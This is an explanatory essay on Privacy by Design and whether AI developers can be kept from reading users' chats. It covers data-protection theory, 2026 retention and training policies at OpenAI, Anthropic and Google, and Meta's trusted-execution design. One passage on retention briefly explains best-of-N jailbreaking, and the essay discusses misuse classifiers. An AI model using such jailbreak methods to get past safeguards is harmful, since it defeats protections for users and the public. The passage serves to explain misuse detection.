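# Architectural non-observability and AI assistants: limiting what a developer can learn about its users

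## What Privacy by Design asks of the organisation that runs a system

Privacy by Design is the view that an organisation should build privacy into a system from the start of its design, instead of writing rules about personal data once the system is running. Ann Cavoukian, a former Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, coined the phrase in the 1990s. Regulators in Europe and North America adopted the idea, and a version of it has been law in the European Union since 2018, under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

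People use "Privacy by Design" for two different demands. The milder one is that an organisation holding personal data should plan carefully how to protect it. The stricter one is that the organisation should be technically unable to observe the people who use its system, so that nobody has to rely on its good behaviour. The difference matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because people share medical worries and drafts of private letters with them. The developer, the company that trains the model and runs the assistant, commonly stores these conversations, lets staff review some of them and trains new models on them. Whether the stricter demand can work for such a system depends on exactly what it requires, and the founding texts of Privacy by Design are less strict than their reputation.

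### From hiding identities to seven principles

Privacy by Design grew out of *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), a joint study by the Registratiekamer, which was the Dutch data-protection authority, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The technical volume divides a generic information system into five processes and examines whether each requires the user's identity. Logging in, access control and audit records do not, because a pseudonym works just as well. Granting privileges requires it only in some cases. A hotel guest can get into the swimming pool by showing a room key, while a visa applicant has to produce a passport. Accounting requires it when the operator must bill users or hold them accountable for misuse.

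The Registratiekamer used this to derive a component called the identity protector, which sits inside the system and replaces the user's real identity with pseudo-identities. The design included an exception for misuse from the start, since what the report calls a "privacy information system" reveals who the user is only to combat fraud. The report named two ways to protect people, recording no data or recording data that cannot identify anyone, and concentrated on the second. That was reasonable for road tolls and electronic payments, but it works less well for conversations.

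Cavoukian then widened the idea. Looking back on its history, Cavoukian, in *Privacy By Design*, recalls that privacy-enhancing technologies had at first seemed to be the solution, and that a more substantial approach later seemed necessary, one that would cover business practices and networked infrastructure as well as computer systems. In October 2010 the world's privacy commissioners, at their annual international conference, unanimously passed a resolution that recognised Privacy by Design as an essential component of privacy protection. The fullest statement of the seven principles is Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design*, a guide that maps them onto the older fair information practices (notice, consent, limits on retention and the like). In brief:

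1. Proactive not reactive: the organisation prevents privacy harms instead of repairing them.
2. Privacy as the default: a user who does nothing still has protection.
3. Privacy embedded into design: the protection belongs to the core of the system.
4. Full functionality: privacy and other legitimate aims can both win.
5. End-to-end security: protection lasts from collection to destruction.
6. Visibility and transparency: outsiders can check what the organisation does.
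7. Respect for user privacy: the individual's interests come first.

Cavoukian comes closest to the stricter demand under the second principle, where she writes, "Wherever possible, identifiability, observability, and linkability of personal information should be minimized." Identifiability was the concern in 1995. Linkability is the ability to tell that two actions came from the same person, even if that person is unnamed. Observability is the ability to see what a person does at all, so minimizing it takes more than pseudonyms. But minimizing observability still allows some of it, and "wherever possible" leaves open who judges what is possible and against which business model.

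In the fourth principle, Cavoukian calls the choice between privacy and security a false dichotomy and holds that designers can have both without impairing function. If this were always true, an operator could never justify watching its users on safety grounds, because a better design would provide the same safety without the watching. But Cavoukian tells designers to reject trade-offs as "often being unnecessary", which implies that some are necessary. The principle cannot settle in advance whether detecting misuse of an AI assistant requires such a trade-off, because that depends on the particular mechanisms.

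Under the sixth principle, a system must operate according to its stated promises, "subject to independent verification". The verifier checks whether the organisation does what it promised. An auditor might confirm that only twelve authorised employees can open user records, as promised, but those twelve can still open them. The principle demands more when an organisation claims that it cannot look at user records, because users cannot see what a distant server does and must take the claim on trust unless someone can check it.

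Cavoukian never requires that the organisation be unable to read its users' data, and much of the guide assumes that it can. The guide calls for strong access control and logging, secure destruction of data at the end of its life, consent to particular uses, and a right of individuals to see and correct what an organisation holds about them. A developer that stored every conversation, restricted staff access, deleted on schedule and invited auditors could claim in good faith to follow most of the seven principles. It would have trouble with the line on observability, but could reply that no less observability was possible.

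### The stricter reading

The stricter demand comes from cryptography and predates the phrase "Privacy by Design". In 1981 David Chaum published a design for untraceable electronic mail built on relays called mixes. As the Tor Project's *Observed terminology in anonymity research* explains, each mix in the series processes a whole batch of messages before passing them on, removing one layer of encryption from each and changing their order, so someone watching the traffic cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones. If different parties run the mixes, one honest operator is enough to hide who wrote to whom, and the sender does not need to know which operator that is. In the same decade Chaum also designed electronic cash that a bank could recognise as valid without being able to tell who had spent it. Both designs protect users from the institution that provides the service.

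Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, gave this line of work its vocabulary. They state every property from the viewpoint of an attacker, a term they use neutrally, so it can include an insider who runs part of the system and breaks no law. For them, data minimisation means first minimising the *possibility* of collecting personal data, then minimising the collection itself. Unobservability, their strongest property, requires that people who are not involved in an action cannot detect that it took place, and that those who are involved remain anonymous even to one another.

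In *Engineering Privacy*, Spiekermann and Cranor (2009) brought the two traditions together and named them privacy-by-policy and privacy-by-architecture. Under privacy-by-policy, the organisation collects data and protects people through notice, choice and rules about use. Under privacy-by-architecture, engineers design the system so that identifiable data does not reach the organisation, chiefly by anonymising it or by storing and processing it on the user's device. Kafura's lecture slides on the distinction, *Design for Privacy* (2009), reduce the design choice to how much a transaction reveals about the user's identity and how much of the work passes through a central server. For example, a map application can send the user's position to the company and receive a list of nearby shops, or it can store the map on the phone and find the shops there without sending anything to the company.

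In *The Challenges of Privacy by Design*, Spiekermann (2012) puts architecture first, in the form of systems that minimise the provider's involvement. Where those are not feasible, "often for business reasons", designers should fall back on defaults and deletion rules that the technology enforces, and where even those fail, on clear notices. Under this ranking, an operator that chooses a lower option has to explain why.

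Engineers make nearly the same distinction between hard and soft privacy. Hard privacy tries to avoid placing trust in any other party, so it minimises what the organisation receives and relies on cryptography to guarantee the result. Soft privacy accepts that users will lose control of their data and have to trust whoever holds it, so it tries to make that trust reasonable through consent tools, dashboards and enforceable policies. In *Can You Engineer Privacy?* (2014), Seda Gürses observed that work on hard privacy assumes people should trust data-processing organisations as little as possible, while work on soft privacy assumes these organisations can earn trust through transparency.

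The softer assumption failed in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic. An app called Luca collected the contact details of visitors to bars and restaurants so that health authorities could reach them after an outbreak. Access was conditional and some protections were in place, but *Designing for data protection* (Marelli, 2024) recounts that the police obtained visitor data from it anyway. Soft privacy still has some worth, since plenty of organisations keep their word for years, but it lasts only as long as everybody with power over the data respects the rule.

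A weakness of hard privacy is that companies seldom want it. In *Regulating Privacy by Design*, a 2011 draft, Rubinstein distinguished "substitute" technologies, which aim at zero disclosure and make legal protection almost unnecessary, from "complementary" ones, which help a firm comply with the law while it continues to collect data. Firms were eager to adopt complementary technologies but rarely built substitutes into their own products, because they made money from the data. Encrypted messaging has since become a large exception. In 2019, Gürses's *Paradigms of Privacy Research & Privacy Engineering* listed WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage alongside the non-profit Signal as examples of the confidentiality approach.

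### Which of the two Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures that put the data-protection principles into effect. The controller must do this both when planning the processing and when carrying it out, and may weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose.

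Article 25 of the GDPR requires neither hard nor soft privacy as such. The only technique it names is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and leaves the organisation holding the data. Elsewhere in the regulation, the requirement to minimise data favours hard privacy, but the right to see or correct one's record works against it, because that right is easiest to honour when the organisation can find and read the record. Lee Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, criticised the article for unclear parameters and methods, and for not being written plainly enough for the engineers who would have to carry it out.

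Data-protection law, like the cryptographers' work, treats the data holder itself as the attacker. Pohle points this out in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, and contrasts it with much engineering work on anonymised statistics, which guards only against third parties. Pohle also warns that architecture may not put a company outside the law's reach. The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, and a company can determine both even when every computation runs on the user's phone.

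A developer can therefore read conversations and still comply with Article 25 if it can show that its measures are appropriate. But what counts as appropriate may change, because the article refers to the state of the art and to cost. A technique that was unusual when a company designed its service becomes harder to dismiss once competitors run it at scale.

### Too vague to build from

Engineers complained early that they could not build anything from the seven principles. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, the cryptographer Claudia Diaz said that the principles "remain vague" and leave many questions open for anyone designing an actual system. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), writing for the EU's network-security agency, found that Cavoukian's approach had no mechanism for fitting privacy into a development process. Lawyers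 treated it as a general principle, and computer scientists often equated it with a handful of tools.

Diaz, with Gürses and Carmela Troncoso, proposed starting from data minimisation and asking in each case which data needs to be hidden from whom. The talk gave two examples. In an electronic petition, the provider has to count signatures, so the design reveals the votes but hides who cast them. In a road-toll system, the provider has to bill each driver, so the design reveals the driver's identity but hides where the car went. Diaz concluded that no checklist can replace an analysis of the particular system, and that a firm might tick a checklist's boxes while the risks remained.

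The later version of this work, which Gürses summarises, states the goal that the seven principles leave implicit, which is to minimise privacy risks and the trust that users must place in other entities. Designers can pursue it by minimising six things: collection, disclosure, centralisation, linkability, replication and retention. This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, because an engineer can list what a user has to trust each party not to do, and then try to shorten the list. It also explains why deleting logs after thirty days protects users less than never receiving them. Deletion reduces the risk, but the user still has to trust the organisation with the logs for thirty days and trust it to delete them.

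The goal does not include a test for when the work is done. Any such test must specify whom the system is secure from and what it is secure against, two questions Pohle borrows from the security engineer Bruce Schneier.

### A working definition of non-observability

For an AI assistant the "whom" is the developer, and the "what" is learning anything about what a user says beyond a short list of things that everybody knows it learns. Cryptographers have a standard way to make such a statement exact. Let *c* be a conversation, including both the user's words and the answers. Let *V(c)* be the developer's view: everything the developer can observe when that conversation takes place. Let *L(c)* be the permitted leakage, the part of the information that the design openly lets through, such as the time of day and the rough length of the messages. The system is non-observable with respect to *L*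 if, for every two conversations *c*₀ and *c*₁,

*L(c*₀*) = L(c*₁*)* implies *V(c*₀*) ≈ V(c*₁*)*.

The sign ≈ means that no feasible test can tell the two views apart. For any efficient procedure *A* that takes a view as input and outputs 0 or 1, the difference |Pr[*A(V(c*₀*))* = 1] − Pr[*A(V(c*₁*))* = 1]| is negligible. Suppose *L* consists of the account, the minute and the message length rounded up to the next 500 characters, and a woman asks at 9.14 about the signs of a miscarriage. If she had instead asked then how to get wine out of a carpet, and received an answer in the same length band, the developer could not feasibly have told the difference.

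Whether a system meets the definition depends on *L*. Every system passes if *L(c)* is the whole conversation, even one that publishes all chats, while almost no system passes if *L* is empty, because even the fact that someone connected is information. A company's claim that it "cannot see your data" therefore means little until the company states the leakage. The definition also permits a safety flag, a signal that a conversation has triggered a misuse detector, as long as *L* includes it. The developer can then tell flagged conversations from unflagged ones, as the designers intended, but must not be able to tell them apart in any other way.

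*V* has to cover everything the developer could see if it tried, as well as what it currently chooses to look at. If a company stores chats it could read but forbids staff to open them, the chats are still in *V*, so privacy by policy fails the test however sincere the policy. On the strictest version, *V* also covers what the developer could see by quietly changing its own software. And *c* should stand for a user's whole history, because one message length reveals very little, while a year of lengths and times may reveal that the user works night shifts or has been through a crisis.

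Contact-tracing apps show that a seemingly harmless item in *L* can reveal what the system is meant to hide. In the decentralised design that Marelli analyses, phones broadcast random numbers over Bluetooth and store the ones they receive. A user who tests positive uploads the numbers her phone sent out, and every other phone downloads the published list and checks it for matches. The server stores only random numbers, but because only infected people upload, anyone who sees an upload and the internet address it came from learns a diagnosis without reading the numbers. (Deployed versions added countermeasures against network observers.) Marelli distinguishes this kind of leak, which comes from the implementation and which better engineering can reduce, from leaks that the system's purpose makes unavoidable. For example, someone who met only one person all day and then receives a warning knows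 who was ill.

The same case shows why the definition refers to a view and not to an amount of data. Centralised and decentralised tracing systems process much the same contact records overall, but they differ in who can see them.

### Why an assistant is harder than a messenger

End-to-end encrypted messaging comes close to meeting the definition. The sender's phone encrypts a message with a key that only the recipient's phone can use, and the company's server passes on the scrambled text. The company can see only the two accounts, the time and the size of the message, so it cannot distinguish between two messages of the same size sent between the same people at the same moment. The company loses little functionality with this design, because it can deliver a message without reading it.

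An assistant, by contrast, relies on a language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly over an enormous body of text. A prompt is the text that the model receives, usually the user's latest message, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. Inference is the calculation that runs the prompt through the weights to produce an answer. It normally takes place on servers that the developer owns or rents from a host company, and those servers need the words of the prompt to carry it out.

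An assistant's server is the recipient of the user's messages, not just their carrier. Encryption between the phone and the server keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but it still delivers the plain text to the developer, whose access the stricter demand is meant to limit. Pfitzmann and Hansen's unobservability does not help here, because it gives the participants in an exchange anonymity towards each other but cannot hide a message's content from its recipient. Unlike their property, non-observability for an assistant allows the developer to know that a conversation is taking place, but requires that the developer not learn what is in it, even though the developer's own machine composes the replies. If there is a solution, it lies in preventing the company from reading what its own machine processes, for instance with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor intended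 to stay unreadable even to the machine's owner.

Hiding the user's name, the remedy of 1995, achieves less for AI assistants than it did for tolls and hotel keys. A developer can let people chat under a pseudonym or without an account, but a message that mentions the writer's village, her job and her son's rare illness identifies her anyway. The classic work on anonymity set this problem aside by assuming that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of messages, but most of what an assistant's user reveals is in that content.

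Trimming the data is no easier. Marelli's method depends on a narrow purpose. A server can "notify the contacts of infected people" while holding almost no data, but if the purpose were "perform contact tracing", it would also handle names, locations and quarantine checks. A general-purpose assistant has about as broad a purpose as a system can have, which is to respond to whatever the user types. The toll company could leave out the route because the bill needs only a sum, but no part of a prompt can be left out in the same way, since any word may change the answer. Developers also tend to add purposes of their own. Marelli singles out "improving customer experience" as the phrase commercial services use to justify gathering data centrally, whatever the product does. An assistant's developer has an unusually direct use for that data, because it can train the next model on the conversations.

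## What AI developers can see of their users' conversations today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all receive their users' messages in readable form. Each company sets its own rules for how long it keeps messages, who may read them and whether it trains on them. These rules differ a good deal between companies and change every few months, so the figures below include dates where the companies give them.

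Suppose a man with a free ChatGPT account asks whether his drinking will show up in a blood test his employer ordered.

### From the phone to the archive

OpenAI's server decrypts a user's message so that the model can process it. Developers encrypt conversations again for storage. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies AES-256, a standard cipher, for business customers' stored data, and Anthropic encrypts stored consumer chats. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not from the developer, which holds the keys unless a business customer has arranged to control them.

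Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, the company records the user's internet address, device, general location and time of access along with the message. It also passes personal data to vendors, including cloud and hosting companies, which are bound by contract to process it only on OpenAI's instructions.

During inference the model may receive more than the latest message, because assistants now have memory features that carry facts from one conversation into later ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026; question-and-answer part updated 26 October) warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise its answers. Users can view, edit and delete a summary of what it remembers. With memory on, the question about the blood test could become a lasting note that the man drinks. Google also collects the model's "thinking steps",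 the intermediate text a model writes before answering, which may contain guesses about a user that he never typed.

The developer then stores the conversation under the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat, archived or not, stays there until the user deletes it. A file saved separately from the chat remains after the chat is deleted. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off.

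### Who reads it

Software examines the conversation first. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, which are models that score conversations for signs of misuse or danger. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a chat for up to two years if its systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and to keep the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore have a record for up to five years that its software had classified a conversation as harmful, without the text needed to check whether the classification was right.

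People read some conversations too. OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to provide support or troubleshoot a problem
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the model, unless the user has opted out

The developer grants access on a need-to-know basis and logs every access. It may also send selected content to outside firms for annotation (labelling examples for training or safety work).

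Human reviewers, some of them contractors, read some Gemini chats, but Google doesn't disclose how many. They judge whether answers were inaccurate or harmful and write better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but it tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Anthropic's staff have no access to consumer chats by default, except when a user submits a chat as feedback or staff review it to enforce the usage policy. If a user has allowed training, a small number of people who work on training can also see the user's chats, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The company separates the chats from the user's ID first, but this does little to protect users whose own words identify them.

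Opting out of training doesn't end human review at any of the three developers. Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety purposes when the user has turned off storage and training, and OpenAI's first three reasons for human review still apply to users who have opted out.

### Training, and how to refuse it

OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. Users who have opted out may still send an entire conversation to training, perhaps without meaning to, if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's users can refuse training by turning off a setting called Keep activity, but if they later submit feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and may use them to improve its products.

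As of October 2026, turning off Keep activity also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including email and documents, and prevents it from carrying out tasks in a remote browser. Losing these useful features makes this a weaker opt-out than one that affects only training.

Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the three. In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, it promised not to train on users' conversations unless its safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had opted in. In August 2025, it replaced this promise with terms that allowed training unless the user disabled it. Wheeler (2025) compared the old and new terms for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such changes. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler classed the revision as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

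Anthropic (2025) presented the change as a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and, after 8 October 2025, had to select a setting to keep using Claude. Both descriptions are fair, though Wheeler's is more useful to people who click through pop-ups without reading them. If users allow training, Anthropic may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back than OpenAI's. When a user turns the training setting off, Anthropic excludes both old and new chats from future training runs. Neither company can remove a conversation from a model it has already trained.

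### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from the visible history immediately and from their systems within 30 days, unless they keep it for legal reasons or to enforce their rules. OpenAI also makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

Google makes a larger exception for chats that a reviewer has seen, which it keeps for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google says this is because the reviewed copy is no longer connected to the user's account. Disconnecting the copy protects the user's privacy from the reviewer, but it also prevents the user from deleting it.

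| | OpenAI (September 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Yes, while Keep activity is on |
| Ordinary chats | Kept until the user deletes them | No fixed period; up to 5 years for training copies | 18 months by default |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Reviewed chats stay up to 3 years |
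| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days; no training | No training | 72 hours; no training |
| Chats that break the rules | No fixed period | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if reviewed |
| Use of chats for advertising | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | None | None |

A temporary chat therefore mainly keeps the conversation out of training and hides it from other people who might open the account. The developer still stores the text for three days or a month.

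### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the privacy policy of 30 April was the first in which OpenAI stated explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners.

The terms for Europe describe the use of conversations most clearly. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (24 August 2026), the company uses past chats to choose advertisements if the user consents. A user who refuses can get generic advertisements, but OpenAI still selects these using the current chat, the user's location and the time of day. OpenAI also offers a free option without advertisements, but with tighter usage limits.

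OpenAI does not give conversations to advertisers, who receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. So the maker of an alcohol-free beer could not look up the man who asked about his blood test. But OpenAI's system would have analysed his question for a purpose unrelated to answering it. Advertising income also gives a developer another reason to keep conversations readable.

The July 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes Claude as ad-free. In October 2026, Google was not using Gemini chats for advertising, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

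### Business customers and zero retention

Businesses get better terms. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare plans or from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Anthropic doesn't train on enterprise data without explicit permission. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days unless the law, its usage policy or a separate agreement requires otherwise.

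These terms protect the business from the developer, but employees may have less privacy because the administrators of a company's ChatGPT account can open its users' conversations. If the man had asked about his blood test from his work account, his employer could have read the question.

Under the strongest contractual protection, zero data retention, the developer does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. In 2026, developers began competing over whether customers could still get it for the most capable models.

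On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30 days of data retention for both, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately and then discards it may miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions. The requirement did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already retaining their conversations.

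OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it said that it would keep offering zero retention to eligible API customers, though it accepted that serious misuse may show only across several interactions. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

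About two weeks later Anthropic softened the rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that also stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Eligible customers would have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pressure from enterprises that could not use the models with sensitive information.

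Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list that runs to 9 November 2026, makes 30-day retention the default for every Fable and Mythos model, including the newest, Fable 5.2. Only eligible organisations can use the zero-retention option, and only for Fable models in their internal business applications. Anthropic describes the option as temporary and may withdraw it.

Both companies have thus accepted that detecting misuse across many requests requires someone to store the requests, and both are moving towards letting the customer do so. This weakens the case that the developer must hold the data, but announcing a monitoring system doesn't show that it catches as much misuse as monitoring by the developer. Unlike a bank, a person with a free account also can't run their own storage and assign staff to investigate alerts.

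Zero retention protects less than its name suggests, because the developer's server still decrypts each prompt and automated systems still check it. OpenAI also makes one exception to zero retention. If its software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, since American law requires it to report such material. This exception is easy to defend, but it means that the system can recognise a certain kind of content and save a copy for a person to review, and that OpenAI and the law determine which kinds are saved.

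### Why developers keep conversations

Two of the four main reasons developers give for keeping what users write are to improve their models and to detect abuse. OpenAI states that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations, and Google also trains on its reviewers' corrections. The argument that detecting abuse can require looking for patterns across many requests applies to consumers as much as to companies. Anthropic adds that thieves sometimes use stolen customer credentials, and that this is hard to detect without a record of normal traffic.

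Developers also keep conversations for debugging. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours partly so that they are available after a system failure, and uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its answers. Finally, the law may require a company to answer a subpoena or keep financial records.

All of these needs are real, but they don't explain the particular retention periods. Google keeps a temporary chat for 72 hours, while OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's investigations may take longer, but neither company's terms include evidence that its chosen period is the right one.

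The quality argument is weaker than the abuse argument in one respect. Developers already let individuals refuse training and exclude most business data from it by default, so they can evidently build good models without any particular person's conversations. None of the three offers consumers a similar way to refuse safety monitoring, which makes sense because the people with most reason to refuse would include those the monitoring is meant to catch. A design that kept developers from reading conversations would therefore be hardest to reconcile with abuse detection and much easier to reconcile with training.

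### Changing the rules after the conversation

Deletion periods, access controls and opt-outs are all privacy by policy, because the developer can read a conversation when it arrives and decides what to do with it afterwards. Some of the controls are technical, but they restrain employees more than the company. Anthropic, for instance, records each human review of retained business data in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log is a good defence against a curious employee, but it would not stop Anthropic from approving more reviewers or more reasons for review.

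The companies change their rules. Google updated its Gemini notice on 5 May 2026 and at least three more times by 26 October. OpenAI wrote in its US policy of 18 May that it "may receive" information from advertisers. By 10 September, it had removed the word "may" and added users' advertising history and interests to the data it collects from people on the Free and Go plans.

Some changes favour users, although users have no more control over these than over unfavourable ones. In 2024 Anthropic kept conversations submitted as feedback for ten years, and it now keeps them for five.

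A developer can also apply a new rule to old conversations. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it applied the change only to new or resumed chats. This excluded most of what people had written under the earlier promise, but if someone resumed an old chat with the training setting on, the new terms applied to it. Anthropic had the older conversations in storage and could have chosen a different limit, subject to the law and its users' reaction.

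Others can also override the promise. A court can order a company to preserve chats that it would normally delete, as OpenAI had to explain to its users during its dispute with The New York Times. OpenAI's policy also allows it to transfer personal data to a successor, along with its other assets, in a merger or bankruptcy. That data would include the man's question about the blood test if he had never deleted it.

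## How a model can answer without its developer reading the conversation

Suppose the man who worried about his blood test puts the same question to Meta AI on WhatsApp, in a mode called Incognito Chat. Meta's servers compute the answer, but Meta says it cannot read the question at any point. Its launch statement, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), says that companies offering other incognito modes still see the questions and answers. This fairly describes temporary chats at OpenAI and Google.

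Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that Meta first designed for tasks such as summarising unread WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, and running such features on ordinary servers would have exposed the messages to Meta. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical white paper last revised on 20 October 2026, describes the system in enough detail to trace a question through it.

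### A computer its owner cannot look into

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program running on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Meta's version runs on AMD processors and uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one, the host. A security processor inside the chip generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the host. The chip encrypts data on its way to main memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled bytes. The chip also records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, which stops the host from swapping in old or altered blocks.

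Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include them. Meta uses NVIDIA's H100, which has a confidential mode that locks debugging ports and performance counters and opens an encrypted channel to the virtual machine. Both measures are needed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. The channel protects the prompt as it travels between the main processor and the GPU. Without the locks, an operator could use memory dumps or performance counters to get around the isolation.

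Inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the model processes the prompt as unencrypted text in a virtual machine, and the hardware only prevents outsiders from reading it. Meta writes the software in that virtual machine and could write a version that copies the prompt out. Much of the engineering therefore goes into letting a phone check which software a machine is running before sending it anything.

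### One question and its answer

Before the man's phone can send his question, it has to prove that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp. Otherwise, anyone could use up Meta's computing capacity. An ordinary login would prove this but would also link the request to his account, so Meta instead issues anonymous credentials, which are closely related to Chaum's untraceable electronic cash. In a typical scheme, the phone picks a random number *t*, computes a scrambled value *H*(*t*) from it, and masks that value with a second random number *r*. It sends the result, *H*(*t*)ʳ, to the issuer, which applies its secret key *k* and returns *H*(*t*)ʳᵏ. The phone then removes the mask to get *H*(*t*)ᵏ.

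Later the phone presents *t* and *H*(*t*)ᵏ together. The issuer can use *k* to check that they match, which shows that it approved this user earlier. But it has never seen *t* before, and because *r* was random, it cannot tell which approval produced them. Meta also limits how many times each credential can be used, which caps how much anyone can use the service.

Meta could defeat the scheme by using a separate key for this man alone. To prevent this, phones get the public half of the key from an outside network company, currently Fastly, and check their credentials against it. If everyone's credentials match the same key, Meta cannot use the man's credential to link his request to his account.

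His internet address could also identify him, so the phone hides it from Meta with a technique called Oblivious HTTP. The phone wraps its request in encryption that only a gateway at Meta can remove, and sends it through a relay that Fastly runs. The relay can read the address but not the request. It removes the address and forwards the rest to the gateway, which checks the credential and picks a machine by region and load.

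The relay also stops Meta from steering the man to a machine it has tampered with, because Meta does not know who is asking when it assigns the machine. Meta calls this non-targetability. An attacker who wanted one person's conversations would have to compromise the whole system, which is harder to do and to hide.

Fastly both distributes the keys and runs the relay, so the user depends on it not to cooperate with Meta. If the two companies pooled their records, they could connect an address to a request, though they still could not read the question. Some features also bypass the relay once the gateway has picked a machine, sending the remaining traffic directly over Meta's network. Meta acknowledges that this may show it the user's address. To prevent targeting in these cases, it relies on random selection among a minimum number of machines and strict limits on retries.

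Before the phone sends the question, the chosen machine has to produce a remote attestation, a hardware-signed report identifying the software it is running. When the virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor computes a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character) of the firmware and the core of the operating system. That core contains the expected digest of the next layer of software, which checks the applications. The chip signs the result with its own unique key, which AMD certifies through a chain ending in a root key built into WhatsApp. The report also has to include a random number that the phone has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.

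A valid report proves that a genuine AMD chip is running a program with a certain digest, but a phone cannot determine from the digest whether the program is harmless. Meta therefore also needs a transparency log. It submits the digest of every security-critical component to Cloudflare, another network company, which numbers, timestamps and signs each entry. WhatsApp will not connect to a machine whose software lacks a valid signature. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs behind the entries so they can look for anything that leaks data. Meta could still write and log a malicious version, but the entry would leave evidence with an outside company.

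Entries for the basic machine image also expire after weeks, and those for models expire after months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and the signature on each list lapses after a day, so a server can't use an old list to hide a recent withdrawal for long. To check for themselves, users can turn on reports in WhatsApp that record what their phone sent and which attestations it received.

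Meta's transparency log is weaker than some others. Many transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of digests whose top value, the root, depends on every entry. Anyone who has saved an old root can ask for a short mathematical proof that the operator has only added entries since then. Two people can also compare roots to check whether the operator has shown them different logs. Meta states in a footnote that its log does not use this structure and is "a simple log maintained by a third party". Its users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to change or remove entries, or to show different logs to different people. Meta also publishes only digests of the model and its built-in instructions and keeps the contents private, which gives researchers less to examine.

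Once the phone has accepted the attestation, it can agree on a session key with the virtual machine. The signed report includes the digest of a public key that the virtual machine generated for this connection, so the phone can verify that the matching private key is inside the attested machine. Only the phone and the virtual machine have the session key. Meta's routing equipment, WhatsApp's servers and the host's operating system handle only encrypted text, so the developer can't read the conversation by intercepting it inside its own network.

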